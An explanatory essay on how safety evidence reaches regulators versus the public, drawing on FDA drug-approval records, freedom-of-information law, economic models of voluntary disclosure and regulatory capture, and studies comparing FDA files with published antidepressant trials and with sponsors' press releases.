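# Disclosure to the Regulator and Disclosure to the Public in Safety Evidence

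## The two audiences for safety evidence

Safety evidence consists of the test results, analyses and incident records that bear on whether a product is safe enough to sell or to keep in use. It has two audiences. The regulator is the government body with legal power over the product. The public is everyone else who has to make decisions about it, such as doctors, buyers, insurers, researchers, judges and legislators. A company can disclose what it knows to both audiences, to only one, or to neither.

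The regulator's file is everything a regulator holds on a product, whether or not anyone else may read it. The public record is everything an outsider can read, including scientific papers, press releases, labels, open databases and, for AI models, the system cards in which developers report a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The two often differ, and when a product has harmed people, it matters which one lacked the evidence, because stricter duties to report to the government would not have helped if the government already had the data. This matters for AI now because companies that train the most capable models let government bodies run tests, or read results, that outsiders cannot see.

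### How the evidence travels

Safety evidence starts with the company that makes the product, because it has the product first and many safety laws require it to do the testing. This company, usually called the sponsor, runs or pays for the tests and submits the results. For AI, the sponsor is the developer. Under US drug law, a sponsor may not sell a new medicine until it has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studies showing that the medicine is safe and works. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) describe a sequence of laboratory and animal tests, three phases of increasingly large human trials, and further trials once the medicine is on sale. Companies with a large stake in the result typically control the later trials. Morten and Kapczynski consider this a key reason to have a drug regulator at all, because somebody without that stake has to look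 at the data.

A sponsor files an application with the regulator before the product goes on sale, then periodic reports, and incident reports when something goes wrong. Inspectors can also visit a factory or trial site and examine its records, which may contain information the sponsor left out of its filings. Most of this evidence is kept together. Under the federal rule on drug files, as printed by the US government's publishing office (GPO, 2013), a single application includes the original submission, the earlier request to test the drug on people, later supplements, reports filed after approval and anything the sponsor has included by reference.

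The public gets less of the evidence than the regulator does, and most of it comes through sources that the sponsor helps to shape. The sponsor decides which trials to write up for a journal, drafts the label (though the regulator must agree to the wording), and writes its own press releases. Under the drug application rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, FDA may even base its public account of an approval on a summary that the applicant wrote. Open databases partly correct for this. Sponsors must register trials beyond the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial database, and post summary results afterwards, but Morten and Kapczynski cite studies in which only about two-thirds of completed trials had reported results by 2019.

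The completeness of a collection of trial data depends on which kinds of data it includes. Metadata describes the plan of a trial, including the protocol, the outcomes the investigators specified in advance, and the statistical methods. Summary data reports the results, in forms ranging from a journal abstract to a clinical study report, which the sponsor writes for the regulator and which can run to thousands of pages. Individual participant data is the raw record for each person in the trial. Outsiders usually have some of the summary data and little else.

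Without the protocol, a reader of the paper cannot tell whether the researchers switched to an outcome they had not planned to measure. Such switching can make a chance result look like a real effect. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who makes twenty independent comparisons on a drug that does nothing therefore has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect.

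### The four combinations

For simplicity, we treat each collection as either full or partial. A full collection contains all the material evidence, meaning evidence that could change a decision to sell, restrict or warn.

| | Full public record | Partial public record |
|---|---|---|
| **Full regulator's file** | Outsiders can check the regulator's work | Informed-regulator case |
| **Partial regulator's file** | Rare and short-lived | Uninformed-regulator case |

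In an informed-regulator case, the regulator held the full evidence but the public record was selective. In an uninformed-regulator case, the sponsor kept material evidence from the regulator. The public record is then nearly always partial too, because a company that hides a result from its regulator is unlikely to publish it. The public can also know more than the regulator, but rarely for long, because the gap closes once someone at the agency reads the same journals or court filings.

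Neither definition depends on whether anybody broke the law. A sponsor in an informed-regulator case may have met every reporting duty. Each definition applies to a period, so a product's classification can change. If a company hides a test result for three years and then files it with the regulator in confidence, the case changes from uninformed-regulator to informed-regulator on the day of filing, even though the public still does not have the result.

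In some mixed cases, the regulator has evidence of a risk but doesn't recognize it. A sponsor may submit a finding but bury it two thousand pages into a study report, where a reviewer may never reach it. A reviewer can also miss a risk that nobody meant to hide. According to Morten and Kapczynski, FDA and its advisory committee overlooked the excess heart risk of the diabetes drug muraglitazar in 2005, and outside reviewers caught it in time to help prevent approval.

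In other mixed cases, the regulator could have asked for the data but did not. For example, US food law lets a company decide for itself that a new additive is "generally recognized as safe" and start selling it without telling FDA. Ulrich and Lurie (2025), in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, a review for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, point out that FDA does not routinely receive the company's reasons for thinking the additive safe, and that the public does not know which additives are coming onto the market. The company has not concealed anything it had to disclose. They think FDA could close this gap by changing its own regulations.

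A regulator may also leave its own findings unpublished. When FDA decides it cannot approve a drug, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter with its reasons, so both know them, but until recently it left publication to the sponsor. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the sponsors' press releases and found that the releases gave the public 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, as Josh Morrison recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026).

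FDA began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025 and promised that September to release new ones promptly, but it has struggled to do so. It suspended publication in April 2026, after an unnamed company petitioned against the policy, and resumed in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). By 12 November, it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency has a fixed timetable and publishes a plain explanation of a refusal on the Friday after the meeting that decided it, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

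### Why regulators keep files closed

A sponsor's file contains information that is valuable to competitors. A trade secret is a formula or process whose value depends on rivals not having it. Confidential commercial information is a broader category, covering material that a regulator may or must withhold because its release would harm the sponsor's business. Morten and Kapczynski report that FDA defines this category fairly broadly and lets companies mark their own submissions as confidential and propose redactions before a requester sees anything.

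Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's text on govinfo lists what an agency may withhold. The exemptions relevant to safety evidence cover properly classified national security material, records that another statute closes, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, internal memoranda, medical files whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy, and law enforcement records whose release could, for instance, interfere with a case. Privacy matters most for data on individual participants, while security matters for test reports that would show an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. An agency may withhold exempt material only if it foresees harm to a protected interest or another law forbids release, and it must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

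The commercial exemption has become easier to claim. From 1974 the leading court test exempted information if its release would cause the submitter substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The worry about future supply is a serious argument for closed files, because a company that fears publication may hand over less. In June 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the test in a dispute over food-stamp sales figures. Under the new standard, according to the Justice Department's guide for federal agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the owner must customarily keep the information private, and agencies should also consider whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of secrecy. The exemption no longer requires proof of competitive harm, at least for requests that predate a 2016 amendment to the Act.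 This standard is awkward for safety evidence because a sponsor can meet the first condition by never publishing its studies.

The Act allows agencies to withhold commercial information but does not require them to, whereas FDA's own rules forbid its release. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, FDA may not even reveal that a medical device application exists before approving it, unless that fact is already public. The agency has long applied much the same presumption of confidentiality to drug applications, though Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that it had moved to end the presumption with a new rule. To Ulrich and Lurie's knowledge, FDA has never corrected a company's misrepresentation of its data during a review, because in the agency's view a correction would confirm that an application existed.

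Under chemicals law, a toxicity study can be public even when another agency keeps an equivalent study confidential. In the govinfo text of the Toxic Substances Control Act, confidentiality does not cover health and safety studies of a chemical already on sale, except for details that would reveal how the maker produces it or the proportions of a mixture. A company that wants to keep other information secret must give a reasonable basis for expecting that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and many claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency must disclose even protected information when that is necessary to protect health from an unreasonable risk, regardless of cost. Treating doctors can obtain protected information under a confidentiality agreement, or before completing the paperwork in an emergency.

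Publishing documents also takes labour, because somebody has to go through each one and black out the protected parts. Scott Gottlieb, who ran FDA from 2017 to 2019 and decided against publishing the rejection letters, later wrote that the issue "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources" (quoted in Life Science Leader). According to Ulrich and Lurie, in the 2024 fiscal year FDA received nearly 12,000 information requests, dealt with 30.1 percent of the complex ones within the 20 working days the law allows, and ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals unresolved.

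Requesters must also describe the records they want, which is hard if they do not know what exists. Even a specific request can take years. The journalist Charles Seife asked in December 2016 for specific reports from two trials of a muscular dystrophy drug, and sued in 2017. He was still waiting for most of the data in summer 2020, according to Morten and Kapczynski, who were both affiliated with the Yale programmes that helped him.

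### What each audience can do with the evidence

A regulator that finds a danger in its file can, depending on its powers, refuse approval, restrict who may use the product, require a stronger warning, demand more tests or order a recall. It can do this without publishing anything, but a full file is enough only if officials read it well and feel free to act on what they find. Morten and Kapczynski doubt that regulators have the resources for this. They add that outside review usually confirms the FDA's decisions, and that this confirmation helps the agency resist pressure from companies, patient groups and politicians.

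Nobody else has those powers or can act on a file that is closed to the public. Insurers decide whether to cover a new drug, medical associations revise their guidelines, and doctors and patients make their first choices, mostly in the months after approval. Independent researchers who get the trial data usually get it years later. Courts can force a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit, but only some products end up in court, and the documents often stay sealed. Investors also read what is disclosed. The law firm Debevoise warned companies in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that once a rejection letter is public, anyone can compare it with what the company told the market, and plaintiffs can cite the discrepancy.

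Legislators belong to both audiences. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee can ask for files the public cannot see. But it needs a reason to ask, and outsiders often supply one. Researchers at Johns Hopkins obtained internal FDA data on the agency's safety programme for fast-acting fentanyl and showed that flaws in the programme had let the drugs reach many patients for whom the risk of addiction and overdose was too high. After press coverage, attention from Congress and an FDA hearing, the agency tightened its prescribing rules.

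Morten and Kapczynski want FDA to publish nearly all its safety and efficacy data, but they insist that data alone produces no insight. Someone has to check the trials, which takes time, money and specialist skill. A sponsor gains nothing by publicising its own negative study, and a rival that paid for the checking would share the benefit with everyone else in the market. Medicine can draw on decades of publicly funded academic research to do this work. Morten and Kapczynski caution regulators in fields without such research against expecting the same results from publication.

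## What theory predicts when only the regulator is told

A duty to publish safety evidence matters only if sponsors would otherwise withhold some of it. Economists have shown that sellers in some markets disclose voluntarily, because buyers treat silence as bad news, so even the seller of a mediocre product does better to reveal the truth. This argument depends on what the audience already knows about the seller's evidence. A regulator often knows a good deal about it and the public rarely does, so a sponsor can have reason to be open with the regulator but selective with the public.

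### Why silence can force disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

Suppose at first nobody labels the boxes and every number is equally likely. Buyers pay for 50 apples, the average. Sellers with more than 50 are underpaid, so they start labelling their boxes. Buyers then realise that an unlabelled box holds at most 50 apples and pay for only 25, so sellers with 26 to 50 start labelling too. Each round lowers the price of an unlabelled box and gives the remaining sellers with the most apples a reason to label theirs, until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain. Economists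 call this unravelling.

Grossman's main result is that the argument works even with a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with, which is common with new products. Buyers can reason through all the rounds at once. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and listed a regulated firm facing its regulator as one possible application. If the listener can detect any withholding, it assumes the missing information is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a listener that can absorb only a few of the available findings. The firm then reports its most favourable ones, and the listener assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those it has seen. A press release or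 a journal abstract is a short report of this kind, and a reader who knows how many findings it was selected from can discount it accordingly.

Both papers assume that the audience knows the seller has evidence, that lying is impossible, that disclosure and checking cost almost nothing, and that the audience is as suspicious as it should be. If these assumptions held for safety evidence, sponsors would withhold only the worst results, and the market would price every undocumented product as if it were dangerous. A sponsor that kept readers' trust while hiding middling results from tests they knew about would contradict the theory.

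Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it brings no benefit and may do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much that buyers can no longer pick out what matters. He advised "extreme caution" in applying this where disclosure is costly. He also conceded that a legal duty seems useful when a product, such as a house, could have so many different defects that buyers don't know what to ask about. A new drug is closer to this case than to the box of apples.

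### When silence works

Milgrom did not explore the case in which the listener cannot verify how many findings the seller has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one answer, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises, the manager may have no evidence and cannot prove it. A manager with bad evidence can then pretend to have none. Since some silent firms really have no evidence, the audience judges silence less harshly than bad results, so firms with bad results gain by staying silent.

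A small example shows how much a sponsor can gain. Suppose that 20% of new products of some type are unsafe. Each safety test gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the product is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe, independently of the other tests. The sponsor runs four tests, and two come out favourable. For someone who sees all four results, the chance that the product is unsafe is

0.2 × 0.4² × 0.6² / (0.2 × 0.4² × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.8² × 0.2²) = 0.36.

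The sponsor now publishes the two favourable results and says nothing about the others. Readers' conclusions depend on how many tests they think it ran.

| Reader | Belief about the tests | Chance of unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with the full file | Sees all four results | 36% |
| Trusting outsider | The sponsor ran only two | 6% |
| Unsure outsider | Two or four, with even odds; the sponsor hides any failures | 14% |
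| Informed sceptic | The sponsor ran four, so the missing two failed | 36% |

The unsure outsider is right to put the risk at 14%, because two favourable results could come from a sponsor that ran two tests and passed both or from one that ran four and passed two. A sponsor that hides two failures still lowers its apparent risk from 36% to 14% without making a false statement. An honest sponsor that ran two tests and passed both also gets 14% instead of the 6% it deserves, because other sponsors may conceal failures.

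The informed sceptic reaches the regulator's figure without seeing any failed results, just by knowing the number of tests. A public register of planned tests could therefore partly replace publishing the results, if people consult it and treat missing results as failures. The studies of disclosure rules discussed later cover how registers have performed. Inferring results is harder in practice than in the example, where all tests are equally informative and can only pass or fail. A doctor who infers that a trial went badly still doesn't know which patients were harmed, or at what dose.

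Readers may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. In the experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could use private information to select a favourable sample, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve. The researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions.

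Unravelling can also stop when disclosure is expensive. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of the field that sellers whose news is only moderately good will then stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) specifies that the cost must exceed what the seller would gain by disclosing. Trade secrets create a cost of this kind, and they also give a sponsor with bad results an innocent explanation for its silence.

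*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) identifies a further condition in the classic models, which is that at least one seller in every silent group would strictly gain by disclosing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that this condition can fail when the audience has only a few options, such as approving or rejecting a product. Suppose a regulator approves anything with a risk below 10%, and two equally common types of product have risks of 2% and 12%. If the sponsors of both submit the same vague summary, the regulator estimates a risk of 7% and approves. The sponsor of the safer product would get approval either way, so it has no reason to say more. A regulator that can only approve or reject should therefore insist on the underlying data even when the summary looks good enough for approval.

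Regulators are better placed than the public to insist on disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, observe that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties, so it can often discover whether a firm has evidence when a private auditor could not. When a regulator uses those powers, a sponsor has little to gain by withholding evidence from it. But the sponsor can still stay silent in public and be taken for one that has nothing to report. These models therefore lead us to expect that a self-interested sponsor will tell only the regulator, even if the sponsor obeys the law and the public is not foolish. If the regulator doesn't know which tests exist, it is no better placed than an outsider who is unsure whether the sponsor has evidence, and the models predict that the sponsor will be selective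 in what it files with the regulator too.

This account would be less credible if sponsors published unfavourable results as readily as favourable ones even when nobody outside knew about the tests, or if their reporting stayed the same after outsiders gained a reliable way to count the tests.

### A regulator that makes mistakes

In the four-test example, the regulator reads its file correctly. Real regulators sometimes miss things, which is a reason to publish even a complete file. Suppose the regulator misses 30% of the dangers a perfect reader would find in its file, and outside reviewers with the same file would miss 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given danger 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). Adding the outside reviewers therefore halves the number of dangers that nobody spots, even though they miss more than the regulator does.

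Independence is a strong assumption, however, because outside reviewers may have the same training as the regulator's staff, use the same statistical methods and start from the same sponsor's summary. If they overlook everything that the regulator overlooks, the share of dangers missed by both stays at 30%. A second reader is valuable mainly for catching different dangers. Reviewers who miss 70% of dangers, but independently of the regulator, would still reduce that share to 21%, and so would help more than an exact copy of the regulator's team.

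More readers cannot help with evidence that the sponsor never submitted. If the file contains no trace of one danger in five, the regulator alone misses 44% of all dangers (the missing 20%, plus 30% of the remaining 80%). If publishing the file adds an independent second reader, the share missed falls to 32%, but no number of further readers can bring it below 20%, because they all read the same incomplete file. Finding the missing evidence requires inspecting the sponsor's records, hearing from an employee or testing the product again.

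Outsiders caught what FDA had missed in the muraglitazar case, but one case does not show how often this happens. Morten and Kapczynski observe that outside review usually confirms FDA's decisions, which could mean that the agency makes few mistakes or that outsiders tend to make the same ones. To test this, reviewers with quite different methods could go through a large set of complete files. If they found almost nothing new, the case for outside review would be weak.

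### A regulator that has been captured

A regulator can also understand its file fully and decline to act. Political scientists and economists call an agency captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite modelled this in *Tripartism* (1991) and again in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, a captured agency maximises a weighted average of the firm's payoff and the public's, with weight α on the firm's.

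Suppose a firm has evaded a rule. If the agency punishes it, the firm and the public each end up with a payoff of 2. If the agency lets it off, the firm gets 4 and the public gets 1. An agency that cares only about the public punishes the firm. A partly captured agency, which gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to the public's, lets it off when 4α + (1 − α) is greater than 2, or when α exceeds one third. Bribery, friendship or years of hearing only one side could produce this result, and better evidence would not change it.

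Ayres and Braithwaite don't think all sympathy for the firm is harmful. They think regulation works best when firms pursue the purpose of a rule and officials overlook technical breaches. In an example they borrow, a company cuts its sulphur emissions with an innovative process, but the agency still insists on the scrubber the law requires. An agency that gave some weight to the company's costs would not insist on it.

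Close and repeated contact encourages both cooperation and capture. A study of 96 Australian agencies, which the book recounts, found fewer prosecutions and more cooperation where the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies and where many inspectors came from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite note that either theory would explain this. Agencies can rotate inspectors to prevent capture, but this breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

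Their solution, tripartism, adds a public interest group as a third party. The group and all its members get access to all the information the regulator has, and the group can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. It also has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Each of these powers would be weaker alone, because the group needs the information to tell whether the regulator had grounds to act, and needs the right to prosecute to do more than complain. According to the book, workplace safety law in most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. Elected union representatives could accompany inspectors, receive their reports and take enforcement action that the inspectors had declined to take.

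The group could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable, so that rival groups, and rivals within the group, can denounce a bad deal and take over its seat. This requires information about deals to circulate freely among the members of many groups. Sharing information with all the members of an organisation that has thousands of them is close to publishing it, and would be hard to reconcile with strict protection of commercial secrets. Weaker groups would also need public money to hire technical experts.

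One critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that the proposal underestimates how many subtle ways interest groups have to exert influence, and concludes that the proposal is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. The objection has some force, because a group that can prosecute can also use the threat of prosecution to pursue its own aims. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" and ask for practical trials. Their theory would be in doubt if agencies proved just as lenient when a well-informed third party was present, or if the groups used their new powers to block sensible compromises.

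### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

The main economic argument against compulsory disclosure is that a firm can avoid having bad news to disclose by not looking for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm decides whether to pay for a test of its product's risk, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested.

In a simple version of their model, a product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The firm earns $25 million if buyers know it is harmless, $9 million if they know it is harmful, and $16 million if they know that nobody has tested it. When disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests earns either $25 million or $9 million, an average of $17 million. That is $1 million more than it expects to earn without testing, so it will pay at most $1 million for the test.

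When disclosure is voluntary, the firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. If half of all firms test, buyers are somewhat wary of a product with no published result, and it earns about $13.4 million. A firm that tests earns $25 million if the result is good and $13.4 million if it is bad, or $19.2 million on average, so the test is now worth $5.8 million. The firm would run a $3 million test only if it could withhold a bad result.

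Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which is. In their model, voluntary disclosure helps only because firms test more and publish the good results, which persuade people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. The extra tests also uncover dangers, but firms keep those results to themselves, so buyers are not warned.

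The argument also does not hold when the government can require the test itself. Drug sponsors cannot skip the trials that FDA demands before approval, so a duty to publish those trials should not deter them. But no regulator can require every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. A disclosure duty might discourage optional tests like these. In the basic model, the two disclosure rules also have the same effect if firms must compensate buyers for all harm, regardless of fault, because buyers then no longer care about the risk.

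The loss that would follow a bad result deters a firm from optional testing, whether buyers or the regulator impose it. Confidential reporting keeps the result from buyers, but a regulator that would take the product off the market discourages testing at least as much as wary buyers do. Secrecy therefore preserves the incentive to test only where the regulator would respond more mildly than the public, and in those cases people outside the agency have the most reason to want the result. Researchers could check this prediction by comparing the number of optional tests before and after a disclosure duty takes effect. If the number did not fall, and the government had not required those tests, the discouraging effect would be too small to matter.

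Models of product approval treat testing as a sequence of decisions. In Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), a sponsor pays for research bit by bit, and everybody sees the results as they arrive. The sponsor profits from approval whether or not the product is good, and it can stop at any time to apply for approval or give up. Approval can go wrong in this model even though the sponsor can't conceal any results.

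Suppose that 20% of products are unsafe and that the regulator, which must answer a single take-it-or-leave-it request, approves a product if the probability that it is unsafe is at most 10%. If research is free and instant, the sponsor keeps testing until the evidence either brings the probability down to 10% or shows that the product has clearly failed. In the limiting case, all safe products and 44% of unsafe ones are approved, so one in ten approved products is unsafe. This happens even though the regulator sees the complete record and reads it correctly, because the sponsor chooses when to stop testing.

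When research is free, the regulator can eliminate both kinds of error by committing in advance to a tougher standard, which Henry and Ottaviani compare to the powers that FDA gained in 1962. Real trials are slow and expensive, and this largely reverses the ranking. A regulator that doesn't pay for research asks for too much of it, sponsors abandon good products early, and society may do better by giving sponsors more control. Evidence that sponsors routinely keep testing after they have enough for approval, or that they abandon no more products when standards rise, would count against the model. The model also assumes that results are open, which is clearly false wherever sponsors publish selectively, though Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft extended the analysis to applicants who withhold information.

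## Studies comparing regulators' files with the published record

The models predict that sponsors will tell the regulator more than they tell the public, and that most of what they withhold from the public will be unfavourable. Researchers can test this when they have access to the regulator's file. They list every trial or decision in it, search for the public counterpart of each, and record what the sponsor dropped or changed.

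### How a file comparison works

FDA's drug files suit this method because the agency receives each trial's protocol before the results are known, so a sponsor cannot later switch to a more favourable outcome measure without the agency noticing. To win approval, the sponsor must report the results of all its Phase II and III trials, the mid-sized and large human trials that test whether a drug works. FDA's statisticians also reanalyse the sponsor's raw data using the methods specified in the protocol, according to *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*.

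After approving a drug, the FDA posts its reviewers' reports online. The reports give the main result of each trial and the reviewer's verdict on it, so an outsider can check whether a matching journal article exists and whether it reaches the same conclusion.

The outsider can also measure how much the selection exaggerates the drug's benefit by running one meta-analysis on the FDA's figures and another on the journals' figures, then comparing the results. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In a trial against placebo, the effect size is the difference between the average improvement in the two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary.

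### Antidepressants

The best-known comparison is Turner and colleagues' *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat placebo on the outcome chosen in advance, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 trials the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, and 11 of the 14 published gave the impression of a positive result, as the review *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises.

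In the published articles, 94% of trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published record exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

Reporting a negative trial as positive distorts the published record more than leaving it unpublished, because it adds a high result to the average as well as removing a low one. *Impact of Reporting Bias* cites an estimate that turning a few negative trials into positive ones can cause as much bias as leaving ten times as many negative trials unpublished.

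The exaggeration also varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reused the 74 trials and found that every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial had published results, but two-thirds of the bupropion trials did not. Replacing the journals' figures with the FDA's lowered the effect size for every drug, by 10% for fluoxetine and by 41% for nefazodone. Since no fluoxetine trial was missing, the 10% drop must have come from how the articles reported their results.

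Readers could not easily have discovered this from the articles. A common way to check for missing trials is a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's effect against its precision. If sponsors have suppressed small, disappointing trials, one side of the plot should have fewer points. For these 12 drugs, the plots of published data showed no such pattern on visual inspection.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

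Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table shows the results for these drugs beside those for the older ones.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Unpublished | 31% | 20% |
| Published trials that looked positive | 94% | 71% |
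| Other trials published with FDA's conclusion | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The gap narrowed for the newer drugs. The exaggeration of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and sponsors reported unsuccessful trials faithfully about four times as often. The 11% for the older drugs is 4 trials out of 37, because the follow-up counted those trials slightly differently. After allowing for whether a trial succeeded, the odds of faithful reporting were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs, but with so few trials, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 26.4.

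All the remaining bias came from two of the four drugs. Five of the seven vilazodone trials were never published in a journal, and the drug's effect size was 0.28 in the published articles but 0.16 in the FDA's data. The articles on the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, agreed with the FDA on every trial.

The other drug with a gap was desvenlafaxine, and two of its trials show how a sponsor can publish a failure and still mislead. FDA found that neither trial had succeeded. The results appeared only in a single article, which pooled the trials and did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The abstract featured the pooled result, which was statistically significant, but the two failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results FDA had reported for the two trials, the effect was 0.10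 and not significant, so the change of method had produced the significant result.

The amount of bias that remains depends on which doses are included. When Turner and colleagues restricted the newer data to doses that FDA had unambiguously approved, the difference between the two effect sizes disappeared. This is reassuring for doctors who prescribe only those doses, but the restriction also removes much of the unfavourable evidence, because FDA approves doses partly on the basis of their trial results.

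Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials explain much of the improvement, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. Their list of the 30 newer trials offers some support for the role of registration. All 22 trials listed with a public registry number were published in journals, including the two in the pooled article, while six of the eight without a number remained unpublished. Among the 15 trials that FDA did not consider positive, the articles matched FDA's assessment for six of the eight registered trials but only one of the seven unregistered trials.

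The theory predicts this result when outsiders can count the tests. But the result is weak evidence that registration caused the difference, because the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when hiding failures was more acceptable. Sponsors may also have been more willing to register trials they meant to publish.

### Other medicines and the effect on pooled estimates

Antidepressants may be an extreme case, because many trials of them fail even when the drug works. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) covered every efficacy trial in the approved applications for new drugs of all kinds from 2001 and 2002. A quarter of the trials were unpublished, and most of those had unfavourable results. According to the commentary *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, articles on the published trials left out a quarter of the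 main outcomes. Where an article and the FDA's review disagreed, the article nearly always favoured the sponsor's drug.

Turner and colleagues report less bias for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs than for antidepressants. Even so, in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, the effect size was 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones. The unpublished trials involved only two of the eight drugs.

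In *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, Hart and colleagues (2012) added unpublished FDA data to meta-analyses that other researchers had published and recalculated the results. Some estimates of a drug's benefit fell, but others rose, which is a reason not to conclude from the studies above that the published record can be corrected by lowering every estimate of benefit.

Adding unpublished trials to a meta-analysis can raise the estimated effect. Suppose the published trials of a drug give a combined effect size of 0.30. A small trial that finds an effect of 0.40 can still miss statistical significance because it had too few patients, and the sponsor may leave it unpublished as a failure. Including that trial would raise the combined estimate. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles have unclear impact on meta-analyses results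 in medical research* also concludes that missing data are a serious threat but do not always change the result. In one comparison it cites, the risk of indigestion was much the same with or without the unpublished data.

The one-third exaggeration that Turner found is therefore an average for one class of drugs in one period. Discounting every published estimate by that much would overcorrect some and undercorrect others, and a reader cannot tell which without the missing results.

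### Refusal letters and press releases

Regulators' decisions can be compared with companies' public statements in the same way. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at FDA and later a co-author of the consumer group's review of the agency, led the 2015 comparison of FDA's refusal letters with sponsors' press releases. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, by the lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015), reports that the 61 letters were dated from August 2008 to June 2013, with 48 about conventional drugs and 13 about biological products.

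Lurie's team broke each letter into separate statements and looked for a match in the sponsor's announcement. Of the 687 statements, the announcements matched the 93 mentioned earlier. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports the breakdown:

| Content of the letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
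| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Sponsors disclosed the need for a new trial far more often than the reasons for it. They may have had little choice, since a new trial costs money and delays sales, and investors would soon notice both. When the regulator's file recorded a higher death rate, only one sponsor in seven mentioned it. That is much easier to leave out, because the file is not public.

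According to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015), 18% of the letters led to no press release, and in 21% of cases a release contained nothing that matched the letter. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that sponsors' statements were typically accurate, but only a minority of releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug. This resembles the disclosure models, in which sellers cannot lie but can choose what to leave out.

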